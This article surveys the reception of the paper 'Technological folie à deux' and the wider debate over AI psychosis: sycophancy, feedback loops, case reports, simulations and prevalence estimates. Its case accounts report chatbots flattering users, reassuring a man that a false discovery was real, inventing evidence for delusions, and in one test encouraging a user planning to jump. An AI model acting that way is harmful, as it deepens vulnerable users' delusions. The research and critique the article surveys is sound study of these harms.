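# The reception of "Technological folie à deux" in the debate over AI psychosis

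## The reports of 2025 and what the paper argued

"AI psychosis" is the popular, unofficial name for delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen while a person heavily uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. It is a set of symptoms rather than one illness. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. Most accounts of AI psychosis describe delusions, and far fewer mention hallucinations or disordered thinking.

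In July 2025, while newspapers were reporting a run of AI psychosis cases, nine researchers offered an explanation in a preprint, *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). They argued that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can each push the other towards a stronger version of a false belief. They called this bidirectional belief amplification and compared its extreme form to folie à deux, a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Nature Mental Health published a revised version on 10 March 2026 (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026).

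"Folie à deux" is French for "madness of two". In the classical account, which *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces to the psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to a close companion who was not previously psychotic. Older diagnostic manuals listed the condition as shared psychotic disorder or induced delusional disorder, but the current ones, DSM-5 and ICD-11, no longer give it its own category. Dohnány and colleagues keep the idea of two parties mutually reinforcing one delusion and leave aside the question of who passed it to whom. They say they use words like "belief" for a chatbot as shorthand for its capacity to play the role of someone who has beliefs.

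Sebastian Dohnány, of Oxford University's Department of Psychiatry, is the first author of *Technological folie à deux*. Commentators often link the paper with Matthew Nour instead, because he is the senior and corresponding author and, according to its submission history, posted the preprint on 25 July 2025. The other authors listed affiliations with Oxford, University College London, Imperial College London, the University of London's School of Advanced Study, an NHS early-intervention psychosis team in Oxford, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

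Three of the paper's nine authors held posts at companies that build chatbots. In the preprint, the authors declared that Murray Shanahan and Iason Gabriel held posts at Google DeepMind and that there were no competing financial interests. In the revised manuscript of March 2026, they removed the statement about financial interests and added that Nour was a Principal Applied Scientist at Microsoft AI, an affiliation also listed in the journal version. None of the nine declared a post at OpenAI, whose model they used in their simulation.

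### The cases

Reports of chatbots feeding dangerous beliefs predate 2025. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2023 BBC story about a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen, and a 2024 Guardian story about a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. In 2025, more people described delusions. For the sentence on suicide, violence and delusional thinking in their preprint's abstract, Dohnány and colleagues cite only a Reddit thread from that year, "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Rolling Stone ran an article on users slipping into "spiritual delusions", and the forum post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* discusses it.

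"Technological folie à deux" cites a story by Kashmir Hill in The New York Times of 13 June 2025, which The Star reprinted as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). The story is mainly about Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began discussing the theory that the world is a simulation with it. An extract in Longreads (2025) includes the reply "This world wasn't built for you." Torres also received a reply that he was waking up. He had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, and he said that the episode almost killed him. Hill also spoke to Allyson, whose account Information for Practice excerpts. Allyson had a bachelor's degree in psychology and a master's in social work. She spent many hours a day in what she felt was contact with nonphysical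 entities, and came to see one of them, Kael, as her true partner instead of her husband.

A profile of Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism, appeared in July. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, ChatGPT led Irwin to believe he had made a major scientific breakthrough, and he was later hospitalized with psychosis.

Hill and Dylan Freedman, who had the transcript, reported the case of Allan Brooks in The New York Times on 8 August 2025, in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). "Technological folie à deux" had appeared as a preprint two weeks earlier, so it could not have drawn on the case, and the journal version does not cite it either. Brooks, 47, was a corporate recruiter on the outskirts of Toronto with, according to DT Next's reprint, no history of mental illness. In May he asked ChatGPT a question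 about pi, which led to a discussion of mathematics and reality, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. Over 21 days and some 300 hours, he came to believe that he had found a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Nolan (2025) puts the conversation at more than a million words. Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT always reassured him. He became convinced that he was under surveillance, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies. He stopped believing in the discovery only after he got an answer from Gemini, Google's rival chatbot.

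The term "delusional spiral" has come to mean a long conversation in which a false belief grows step by step with a chatbot's support.

### How the loop works

Dohnány and colleagues start with how companies train chatbots. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters score sample replies and the developer tunes the model towards replies that score well. Like other people, raters favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reason their way to comfortable conclusions (motivated reasoning). They therefore give replies that agree with them higher scores than accuracy warrants, and the tuned model produces more such replies. This tendency to agree with and validate the user is called sycophancy.

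Dohnány and colleagues describe sycophancy as a proxy failure. The developer wants replies that serve the user's long-term wellbeing but can measure only approval in the moment, and optimising for approval makes it a worse guide to wellbeing. They compare this to judging scholars by citation counts. They also cite a study in which training chatbots to give more empathetic replies made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes. Users may prefer chatbots that flatter them, which gives companies little commercial reason to stop. In the June story, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more harshly, telling Hill that to a corporation a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user", as quoted by Longreads.

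The second step is adaptation. Each time the user sends a message, the system gives the model the whole conversation so far, along with any standing instructions and, in some products, stored notes about the user. The model does not change between messages, but its replies depend on everything in that input, so a chatbot can take on a tone or character that suits the user. In the preprint, Dohnány and colleagues suggest that even the difference between "thanks" and "thanks!" can affect later replies. According to Longreads' summary of the August story, Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of the chatbot Claude at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that what they are saying has become absurd and correcting course.

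"Technological folie à deux" also considers why users find chatbots persuasive. Between people, a confident tone is useful evidence, because people who are sure of something often have grounds for it. A chatbot sounds fluent and confident whether or not it is accurate, and users tend to underestimate how much it agrees with them for the sake of agreeing. Confirmation bias makes welcome replies more persuasive, and so does anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing feelings, intentions or consciousness to things that are not human. Someone who has come to see the chatbot as a friend may treat its agreement as the considered view of a companion who knows them well, although the paper acknowledges that direct evidence for this link is limited.

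After the chatbot supports a belief, the user restates it more firmly. That message becomes part of the input for the next reply, which supports the firmer version. According to Dohnány and colleagues, this loop can strengthen both the belief that drives the symptoms, such as a suspicion of coworkers, and the user's attachment to the chatbot. They argue that neither the model's sycophancy nor the user's bias would be enough on its own, so testing either one in isolation will miss the danger.

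Other people normally help correct a person's false beliefs, because they get bored, disagree, or ask for proof. A chatbot is liable to back down when challenged, and a user who dislikes its answers can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. If chatbot use also replaces time with other people, the user loses the main source of correction. In its preprint version, "Technological folie à deux" calls this an "echo chamber of one", in which the user hears a distorted and amplified version of their own interpretation that sounds like an independent opinion.

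Brooks's three weeks match this account fairly well. He repeatedly looked for correction, but he asked the chatbot whose earlier replies had helped build the belief. The answer that changed his mind came from Gemini, which had not been part of that conversation. One case cannot settle the matter, and Gemini may simply have been less sycophantic.

### Who the authors expect to be most at risk

"Technological folie à deux" argues that the mechanism can operate in anyone, with subtler effects in most people, and that the worst outcomes are likely among people with existing mental health difficulties. The preprint points to the roughly 3% of the population who will experience psychosis. Nour and a co-author, Alastair Reid, say they have seen similar patterns in their UK clinics, in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

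"Technological folie à deux" bases its argument about psychosis on how people weigh evidence. Studies have found that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little information, a pattern known as jumping to conclusions. One interpretation is that they give new information too much weight relative to what they already believed. If so, a few validating replies from a chatbot would shift their beliefs more than they would shift someone else's.

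Socially anxious people may come to prefer a chatbot to human company because it carries no risk of rejection and has no needs they must consider. This avoidance brings short-term relief but leaves them fewer chances to test their ideas on other people. Dohnány and colleagues extend the point to people with insecure attachments, and suggest that people with autistic traits may be more prone both to humanise a chatbot and to substitute it for company they find difficult.

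Isolated people are likely to use chatbots more often and for longer, and earlier research found that lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in gadgets. "Technological folie à deux" cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT that associated heavy chatbot use with loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, a pattern accounted for by a subset of the most isolated participants. Psychiatric diagnoses and isolation often occur together, so the same person may be too easily persuaded by a chatbot's replies and have nobody to check them with.

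The reporters found no relevant history of mental illness in either Torres or Brooks. Their cases are compatible with a mechanism that can affect anyone, but they don't support the claim that prior vulnerability raises the risk.

### The simulation

"Technological folie à deux" used simulated conversations to test whether the two-way effect would appear at all. One OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, filled three roles. One instance played the user, in one of five versions with differing degrees of paranoia about the workplace. A second played the chatbot, in one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The personas represented styles that a real chatbot might plausibly drift into over long use. A third instance read each message separately and rated its paranoia from 1 to 10. Running each of the 30 pairings of user and chatbot ten times produced 300 conversations of ten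 turns each.

Every conversation opened with the same complaint from a simulated user: "I noticed my team didn't invite me to lunch yesterday." The user then asked whether the team was trying to exclude them, and conceded that they might be overthinking it but said it felt intentional.

Suppose the rater gives that message a 3 (the ratings and turns here are invented to show the mechanism). An inquisitive chatbot might ask whether anyone had planned the lunch, or whether others had missed it too, which would make the innocent explanation somewhat more plausible. A paranoia-reinforcing one might reply that the omission does sound deliberate. The user now has what looks like an outside opinion that it was a snub, stops mentioning overthinking, and brings up an unanswered email. The chatbot's next input contains the lunch, its own earlier agreement and the email, and a reply consistent with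 all of them will be more suspicious than the last. If the final message is rated 7, the conversation's amplification score is 4, the last rating minus the first. In the example selected for publication, "Technological folie à deux" identifies sycophancy and adaptation in the chatbot's replies, and confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and anthropomorphism in the simulated user's.

"Technological folie à deux" then tested whether, across all 300 runs, the paranoia in one party's message predicted the paranoia in the other party's next message. The statistical models controlled for the pairing, how far the conversation had run, and each party's tendency to stay at its own earlier level.

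| Direction of influence | Journal version (2026) | Preprint (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's message on the user's next message | 0.374 | 0.365 |
| User's message on the chatbot's next message | 0.450 | 0.524 |

If the journal figures are read as points on the ten-point scale, when a chatbot's reply was one point more paranoid, the user's next message tended to be about 0.37 points more paranoid. When the user's message was one point more paranoid, the chatbot's next reply tended to be 0.45 points more paranoid. Both effects had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce an association at least that strong less than once in a thousand tries.

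The influence therefore ran both ways, as the theory requires, and was somewhat stronger from user to chatbot. This does not by itself amount to runaway growth, because the product of the two figures implies that a one-point rise in the user's paranoia returns to the user through the chatbot as about 0.17 of a point. Whether paranoia climbs or levels off during a conversation must also depend on how far each party's paranoia persists from turn to turn, and on the persona the conversation began with. The same coefficients apply to decreases, so a calmer reply tends to precede a calmer message. Dohnány and colleagues present the runs as a proof of concept that shows how the chatbot adapts to a user's paranoia, and accept that simulated users can tell them little about human minds.

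### What the authors wanted done

"Technological folie à deux" questioned whether existing safeguards would catch a process like this. Companies often test models in short, fixed conversations, while real ones can go on for days. Filters look for overt danger, such as a statement of suicidal intent, and don't detect a belief that hardens a little with each message. People with disordered thinking may also write in ways that are rare in the training data, which makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

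Dohnány and colleagues called for further research and asked companies to test their models against simulated patients and to measure sycophancy before release. They also proposed a central system for reporting harms, based on the "yellow card" scheme through which people in Britain report the side effects of medicines. For clinicians, they drafted seven groups of questions on topics such as how often a patient uses a chatbot, whether the patient sees it as a tool or a companion, and how the patient feels when unable to use it. The question closest to their theory is "Has the chatbot confirmed unusual experiences or beliefs that others have questioned?"

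## Who took up the feedback-loop account, and how they used it

Some people who welcomed Dohnány and colleagues' argument restated it in detail or built on it. Others cited the paper once, often just for its name. A few made the comparison with folie à deux, or a similar one, without mentioning the paper. They all worried about what happens when a chatbot repeatedly agrees with someone and nobody else joins the conversation.

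### Newsletters and forums

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the preprint's mechanism and policy proposals, but not its simulation, in issue 424 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, on 11 August 2025. He emphasised the idea that the risk grows as chatbots improve. On this argument, a system that remembers more about its users, adapts to them more closely and handles more of their daily tasks gives them more reason to treat it as a person, which makes them easier to influence.

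The evidence for that last step is thin. In the journal version, Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of a general-knowledge task in which users' beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious was a poorer predictor. They raise the possibility that, if this holds more widely, a chatbot could become more persuasive to the general population just by getting better at answering questions, without seeming more like a friend.

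Clark repeated the preprint's recommendations for clinicians and companies, and its call for regulators to hold chatbots that serve as companions to the standards of care they expect of human clinicians. The journal version recommends those standards only for systems that companies explicitly market as medical devices. For general-purpose chatbots, it cites duties under the EU AI Act, such as adversarial testing and tracking serious incidents. Clark himself added that it is difficult to draw the line between censoring a system and leaving its users free to decide how to use it.

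Niall Boyce, the founding editor of The Lancet Psychiatry, used the paper's phrase as the title of a newsletter item that August, *A technological folie à deux*. He called the mechanism plausible but stressed that there was no solid epidemiological evidence that chatbot use was causing a wave of new psychosis cases. He still considered the news stories reason enough to think carefully about the safety of systems that talk to people without human supervision.

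Boyce described the simulated conversation about the missed lunch. He pointed out that the chatbot first said the colleagues might not have meant to leave the user out, and later said it seemed deliberate. He also relayed the proposal for a yellow-card scheme, and he put finding out whether the problem was real ahead of any remedy.

He then asked why mental health professionals had taken so long to notice. The technology had moved fast, but he suspected that psychiatry's diagnostic categories were also part of the reason. A team that builds a chatbot for anxiety or depression may never think about psychosis, because the manuals list it separately, even though some of its users will be at risk of it. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that conversations with generative AI could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly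 because the exchanges feel so realistic.

AI-safety researchers were more interested in how particular models behave. Tim Hua published *AI Induced Psychosis: A shallow investigation* on 26 August 2025, according to the topic page *llm induced psychosis* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers post. Hua had one model, Grok-4, play nine users with worsening delusions. Each sent twelve messages to each of eleven chatbots, and Grok-4 then graded the replies. After publication he added Dohnány and colleagues to his related work because they had used a similar set-up. He found their framework interesting but thought his results showed that chatbots respond differently from one another. DeepSeek-v3 encouraged a user who planned to leap from a peak, while Kimi K2 did not entertain the delusions at all.

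That is a fair criticism of the original simulation, in which a single model played every part. But Dohnány and colleagues let the simulated user react to the chatbot, whereas Hua's instructions made each simulated user deteriorate on schedule, whatever the chatbot said. His results therefore cover only half of the feedback loop: they show how chatbots respond to a worsening user but cannot show whether their replies make the user worse.

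Another post on the forum, *A Simple Model of AI "Psychosis"*, describes a spectrum of mood that runs from hypomania, a milder state of raised mood and energy, through mania to psychosis brought on by mania. Each stage is orders of magnitude rarer than the one before. The post explains how chatbots could push people along this spectrum but does not try to prove that they do. Nour and Reid had reported mania as well as psychosis among their patients, so the two accounts may overlap. Allan Brooks's 300 hours of conversation in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day, would fit either a manic episode or a belief that kept giving him more to work on, and the hours alone cannot show which it was.

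LessWrong's preferred evidence later changed. By April 2026, the forum's *llm induced psychosis* (2026) recommended an analysis of real chat logs from 19 users as probably the best academic account.

### The King's College preprint and the press

*Nature*'s explainer of 18 September 2025, *Can AI chatbots trigger psychosis?*, discussed the simulation alongside *Delusions by design?*, a preprint from that summer in which Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 reported cases. Much of the other press coverage went to researchers who, like Morrin's group, had studied cases. In an argument close to that of Dohnány and colleagues, Morrin's group wrote that chatbots may mirror, validate or amplify delusional ideas, especially in users vulnerable to psychosis, partly because companies design them to keep people engaged. They left open whether a chatbot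 could bring on psychosis in someone with no earlier vulnerability.

Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* devoted an article to the King's College work and did not mention Dohnány and colleagues. Morrin told the magazine that the effect was "a sort of echo chamber for one". He and his colleagues had found three recurring themes: a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI was sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. The users showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. The article also quoted Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the research. She said chatbots are agreeable because "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like", and Dohnány and colleagues begin their account with the same explanation.

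Landymore then reported the findings for Futurism. In December, Sapatkin's *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (2025) covered them for a trade magazine read by healthcare managers, and noted that there appeared to be few cases, though no one really knew the number. When a version came out in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026, the Guardian reported on it, and Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* relayed the story to a technology audience.

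Morrin's cases probably made the better news story because they involved real people and recognisable themes, while Dohnány and colleagues had a theory and 300 conversations between copies of a language model. But Morrin and his colleagues had taken their cases from media reports, so journalists who covered the study were partly reporting on earlier journalism. Each new article made the evidence look broader without adding any cases.

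In the journal version, Dohnány and colleagues write of a "single-person echo chamber" and cite a 2024 paper called *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers*, so the similar wording does not show that either team borrowed from the other.

Their remedies differ more than their diagnoses. Dohnány and colleagues direct most of their requests at companies, regulators and clinical services. Morrin and his colleagues start with the individual patient, who might give the chatbot personal instructions in advance, agree to regular check-ins, and write a digital version of the psychiatric advance statement, in which a person records while well how they want to be treated in a crisis. They hope a chatbot set up this way could help prevent a relapse. The plan depends on patients already knowing they are at risk, so it would have done little for Brooks or Eugene Torres, who had no relevant history of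 mental illness.

### A comparison from the ward

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, came to the comparison with folie à deux through his own patients. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he describes the condition as two people with early delusions who "interact and reinforce each other", and says he sees something similar with chatbots. The article does not mention "Technological folie à deux", in which Dohnány and colleagues adopt the same interpretation. Sakata says the chatbot deteriorates as well: "You talk to it long enough, it starts to hallucinate, too."

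Sakata had treated twelve people for recent psychotic episodes that he thought chatbot conversations had made worse. All had severe symptoms, needed inpatient care and had recently been using chatbots obsessively. Many had other risk factors, including existing mental illness, substance use, pregnancy and infection. These cases are better evidence than a newspaper story because a doctor had examined the patients, but they cannot show how much the chatbots contributed. That would require a comparison with similar patients who had not used chatbots.

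His position on cause is not entirely consistent. He says that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but speeds up and intensifies illness in people who are already vulnerable. He then compares chatbots to cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer but do raise the risk. Doctors readily say that smoking causes lung cancer. If the comparison holds, chatbots also cause some psychotic episodes, in the ordinary sense that those episodes would not otherwise have happened. Dohnány and colleagues allow for this stronger possibility when they write that the loop can, in the extreme, "precipitate and maintain" symptoms.

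Others were clearly making the comparison to folie à deux too. Another psychiatrist, Scott Alexander, gave his Astral Codex Ten essay *In Search Of AI Psychosis* the subtitle "Folie a deux ex machina".

### The phrase in academic writing

Academic papers have often taken up the phrase "folie à deux" more than the argument behind it. In the clearest example, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025), Hudon and Stip, two psychiatrists at the Université de Montréal, cite Dohnány and colleagues once, for the idea of a "digital folie à deux".

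The citation comes in a passage on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want or intend. Some people with psychosis read too little or far too much into other people's behaviour. Hudon and Stip suggest that a person with either difficulty may come to see a chatbot as an understanding companion with motives of its own. The chatbot's replies then seem to confirm this, making it what they call a "passive reinforcing partner" in the delusion. The word "passive" weakens the original idea, in which the chatbot also actively influences the user.

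Elsewhere in the article, Hudon and Stip come closer to the feedback loop, but without citing the paper. They compare chatbots with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which a therapist builds trust and uses it to help the patient question a fixed belief. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are recording him (an invented case). A therapist would take the fear seriously, ask what else might explain the noises he hears, and perhaps agree on a small test, such as having a friend come and listen. A chatbot that tells him his suspicion makes sense will calm him for the evening but give him less reason to try the test. Therapists call seeking this kind of relief a safety behaviour. It eases the fear for now but stops the person from learning that the fear was unfounded.

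This is probably the most useful thing a clinician has added to the supporters' case, because it explains how validation could do harm even when the chatbot contributes no false belief of its own, and it suggests a remedy. Hudon and Stip want chatbots to respond to delusional themes with curiosity, uncertainty and prompts that test reality. They also propose studying "dose", meaning whether more hours of use, or more use at night, goes with worse symptoms in people who are already vulnerable. Their plan for reporting incidents, modelled on the monitoring of drug side effects, closely resembles the yellow-card proposal, but they do not attribute it to Dohnány and colleagues. They present the whole framework as ideas to test and make no causal claims.

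*Speaking to No One* (2026) lists the paper in its references and has a section called "Folie à deux technologique". The article draws on the "double bind", a term from 1950s research on schizophrenia for contradictory messages that a person can neither reconcile nor escape. It argues that talking to a chatbot produces a lasting tension of this sort, which in some cases settles into a shared interpretation that resists outside correction. On this account, the chatbot need not believe anything, and the conversation only has to reproduce the conditions in which two people come to share a delusion, such as isolation from anyone who might contradict them. This defends the name more carefully than Dohnány and colleagues do, since they deal with the chatbot's lack of beliefs in a brief note on terminology.

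Other texts use the paper mainly as background. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduces the phrase and the mechanism before setting out its own four-phase account and tests of chatbots. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* treats technological folie à deux as one of several ways researchers have framed the subject. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist who has published a case report of new-onset AI-associated psychosis, cited the paper in a 2026 column.

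### The amplification spiral

In June 2026, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin published *Characterizing the spiral*, the fullest attempt to build on the mechanism. They include Dohnány and colleagues' paper among eight key contributions to the field. Their own model, the "amplification spiral", takes its name from people who have been through such episodes, and they describe it as compatible with bidirectional belief amplification. They keep folie à deux only as a metaphor.

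Their summary slightly overstates what the paper's simulation showed. They say it demonstrated that chatbot sycophancy and user paranoia create feedback loops, but a language model played the user, and the statistics tracked paranoia in the messages without measuring sycophancy separately.

In their new model, Augustin and colleagues separate chatbot behaviors that Dohnány and colleagues mostly treat together as adaptation. One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot picks up the user's words and sentence patterns. Another is hyperpersonalized generation, Augustin and colleagues' term for producing new material from the user's history and ideas. They distinguish both from sycophancy, which they define as validating the user without challenge.

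In one reported case, a man asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The reply began with "Great eye" and full agreement, which is sycophancy. ChatGPT then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. These claims went beyond sycophancy because they supplied new evidence for the delusion.

Augustin and colleagues have evidence of linguistic alignment from conversations with real users. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the model's style more gradually. In a second dataset of 8,011 conversations, which involved 1,500 people from 75 countries and older models, both sides also adapted their choice of words, and the chatbots adapted more. Dohnány and colleagues had found the same imbalance in their simulation. This match gives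 the theory limited support, because the real conversations show people and chatbots converging on wording, and it remains unknown whether closer mirroring makes a delusion more likely.

Splitting the mechanism into three components should make it easier to test. A company could tell a chatbot to keep the user's tone but disagree, or to agree briefly and add nothing, and researchers could then see which change most slowed the growth of a belief. Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy matters most. They acknowledge that each component has some evidence of its own, but that nobody has yet shown that the three together produce a delusion. Futurism presented the model as an intriguing new way to understand delusional spirals.

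Augustin and colleagues also change the account of who is at risk. They borrow a distinction from Flathers and colleagues between a chatbot as an "amplifier", which worsens existing symptoms of psychosis, and as a "catalyst", which brings on new symptoms in someone previously well. The research on jumping to conclusions that Dohnány and colleagues rely on helps explain mainly the amplifier cases. For people like Brooks, Augustin and colleagues think conspiracy beliefs and cults are better comparisons, because they also show how ordinary people can lose touch with reality when nobody around them disagrees. They concede that their spiral describes a process but does not explain why it affects only a minority of users.

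## Who found the evidence too thin or the label wrong

Most of the doubters were addressing the wider debate over AI psychosis, and several never mention Dohnány and colleagues. Some thought the reported cases proved very little. Others accepted the cases but thought the popular name misdescribed them. Other doubts concern the paper itself, because its comparison with folie à deux and its simulation may not carry over to real people.

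### Evidence from news stories and a few clinics

Dohnány and colleagues drew their evidence of serious harm from three news stories, a Reddit thread and some patients whom Nour and Reid had seen. They do not say how many patients there were, what those patients believed or how the chatbots replied. The Guardian story was about a suicide, so even less of the evidence concerned delusions. In *A technological folie à deux*, published within weeks of the preprint, Niall Boyce stressed the lack of solid epidemiological evidence for a wave of new cases.

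Academic research had not filled the gap by that autumn. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, searched five databases in September 2025 and updated the search in early November. Of the 119 articles they included, seven focused on AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh, *The Psychogenic Machine*, tested how chatbots reply to simulated users. None of the seven measured how a chatbot's agreement affected a patient's symptoms. The reviewers found 36 articles on emotional dependence on chatbots, 19 of them correlational studies.

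Diel and colleagues conclude that research on AI psychosis "remains largely speculative and basic", a judgment about the whole field as of late 2025. They discuss bidirectional belief amplification but do not single it out as weaker than the other theories. They suggest that research may be scarce because cases are rare and patients are hard to study ethically.

John Torous, the review's second author, had another reason for doubt. He specialises in treating psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and he told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. He feels comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in people with no history of it. He warned that news reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. The people in these reports were often also staying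 up all night and isolating themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

His experience deserves weight, but it is also an impression, and Keith Sakata formed a different one from his twelve patients in San Francisco. Patients may also not mention a chatbot unless asked, and the clinical questions that Dohnány and colleagues drafted would help clinicians find out.

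In an Astral Codex Ten essay that does not name Dohnány and colleagues, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is. He asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer. The main question was whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, with "close" meaning family, co-workers and their hundred closest friends. He got 4,156 responses and assumed that each covered about 150 people, or 623,400 in total. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

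To check the method, he also asked how many of these people were named Michael or had an identical twin. The answers were close to the known rates (1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels, and 0.3% against 0.4% for twins). This suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that readers can recognise psychosis in a colleague as reliably as they know the colleague's name.

Sixty-six of the readers' descriptions were clear enough to classify. Alexander set aside six as not really psychotic, such as cases of people treating an AI as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60 into four groups.

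| What the reader reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness diagnosed before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use or PTSD | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd beliefs that fell short of clear psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

Only the last group fits the popular picture of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. It makes up a tenth of the cases, so Alexander put the strict rate at one in 100,000 people a year. That figure is based on six second-hand descriptions, and a friend describing a case may not know about an earlier diagnosis. Alexander offered both rates as order-of-magnitude estimates.

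The strict rate is compatible with what Torous saw, by a rough calculation that neither man offers. The preprint by Dohnány and colleagues gives a 3% lifetime risk of psychosis. Spread over an 80-year life, that is around 38 new cases per 100,000 people each year. A single clinic would be unlikely to notice a rise to 39.

Alexander also wondered whether chatbots were making people ill or "just catching the attention of people who were crazy already". His survey gives the sceptics some support, since 38 of the 60 had an earlier illness or an obvious risk factor. But an earlier illness doesn't rule out a role for the chatbot. Alexander himself describes a typical patient whose bipolar disorder is under control for years, until a work deadline causes a few nights of bad sleep and sets off a manic episode.

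Alexander suspects that something similar happens in the worst chatbot cases. A delusion is exciting, the excitement keeps the person awake, and lost sleep makes a prone person more delusional. Unlike Dohnány and colleagues' loop, which runs through the conversation, this one would continue after the user stopped chatting. If both loops are real, a fairly weak influence from a chatbot could have severe results in a few people. Alexander presents this as a working theory, and his survey did not test it.

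The neuroscientist and psychiatrist Michael Halassa, in *AI Psychosis?*, objected to press coverage that cast chatbots as predators. He argued that chatbots have no intent and amplify patterns of thought already present in the user, as a private journal or an online forum can, but more powerfully. He also suspected that the coverage was shaping the cases, since someone in distress may find it easier to be the victim of an AI than to admit to an underlying vulnerability. If so, the accounts of people who came forward after the first big stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because those stories had already given them a way to explain what happened.

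Halassa was criticising the media and does not cite Dohnány and colleagues. His own account is close to theirs, since their loop needs no intent either. He concedes that some documented cases involved people with no apparent history of mental illness, which are the hardest for him to explain. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported one such patient, who had no earlier psychosis or mania, though stimulant use and lack of sleep complicate the case. Petrova (2026) reported in *AI and mental health* that researchers have since searched patients' health records and found instances of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs. Stevie Chancellor, the computer scientist who commented on the King's College cases for Scientific American, said that AI "can spark the downward spiral" but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

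Dohnány and colleagues had already conceded much of this objection. In both the preprint and the journal version, they call the reports anecdotal and say that causality is difficult to infer from them. The journal version moves this caveat from before the sentence about Nour and Reid's patients to after it, so it now seems to cover those patients too. Yet in both versions they also describe the concerns as "already manifesting in clinical practice with serious consequences", which is too firm a statement for a few undescribed patients to support.

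### What the name covers

Objections to the term "AI psychosis" mostly do not affect "Technological folie à deux". Dohnány and colleagues list the term among the keywords of the journal version, but their argument does not depend on it. Morrin's group found delusions but little else in its 17 cases, so a term based on "delusion" would have described those cases better.

Two philosophers, Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, make the fullest case against the term "AI psychosis" in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They think it lumps together conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to keep apart. One definition they criticize, from *The Psychogenic Machine*, covers any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of an AI system. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after long chatbot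 sessions has AI psychosis. Such a person has not lost contact with reality and often knows that the worry is a symptom.

Nielsen and Osler then argue that doctors can learn little from the fact that the delusions are all about AI. They follow the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers in separating the content of an experience from its form. A person can see, remember, imagine or hallucinate the same white mouse. Similarly, a person may be convinced that the neighbours are spying because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatment. The form of the AI delusions is not new either, since patients had messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions long before chatbots. Nielsen and Osler borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" to describe this.

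Alexander raises the related point that psychiatrists do not count a belief as a delusion if it is widespread in the believer's culture, so they never diagnosed QAnon followers with "social media psychosis". A strange idea that a thousand people get from social media is called a conspiracy theory, but if chatbots lead a thousand people to a different strange idea each, every one of them may look psychotic. He asks whether this is a real difference or "an accounting convention". The 16 people in his survey with odd beliefs but no clear psychosis are borderline cases.

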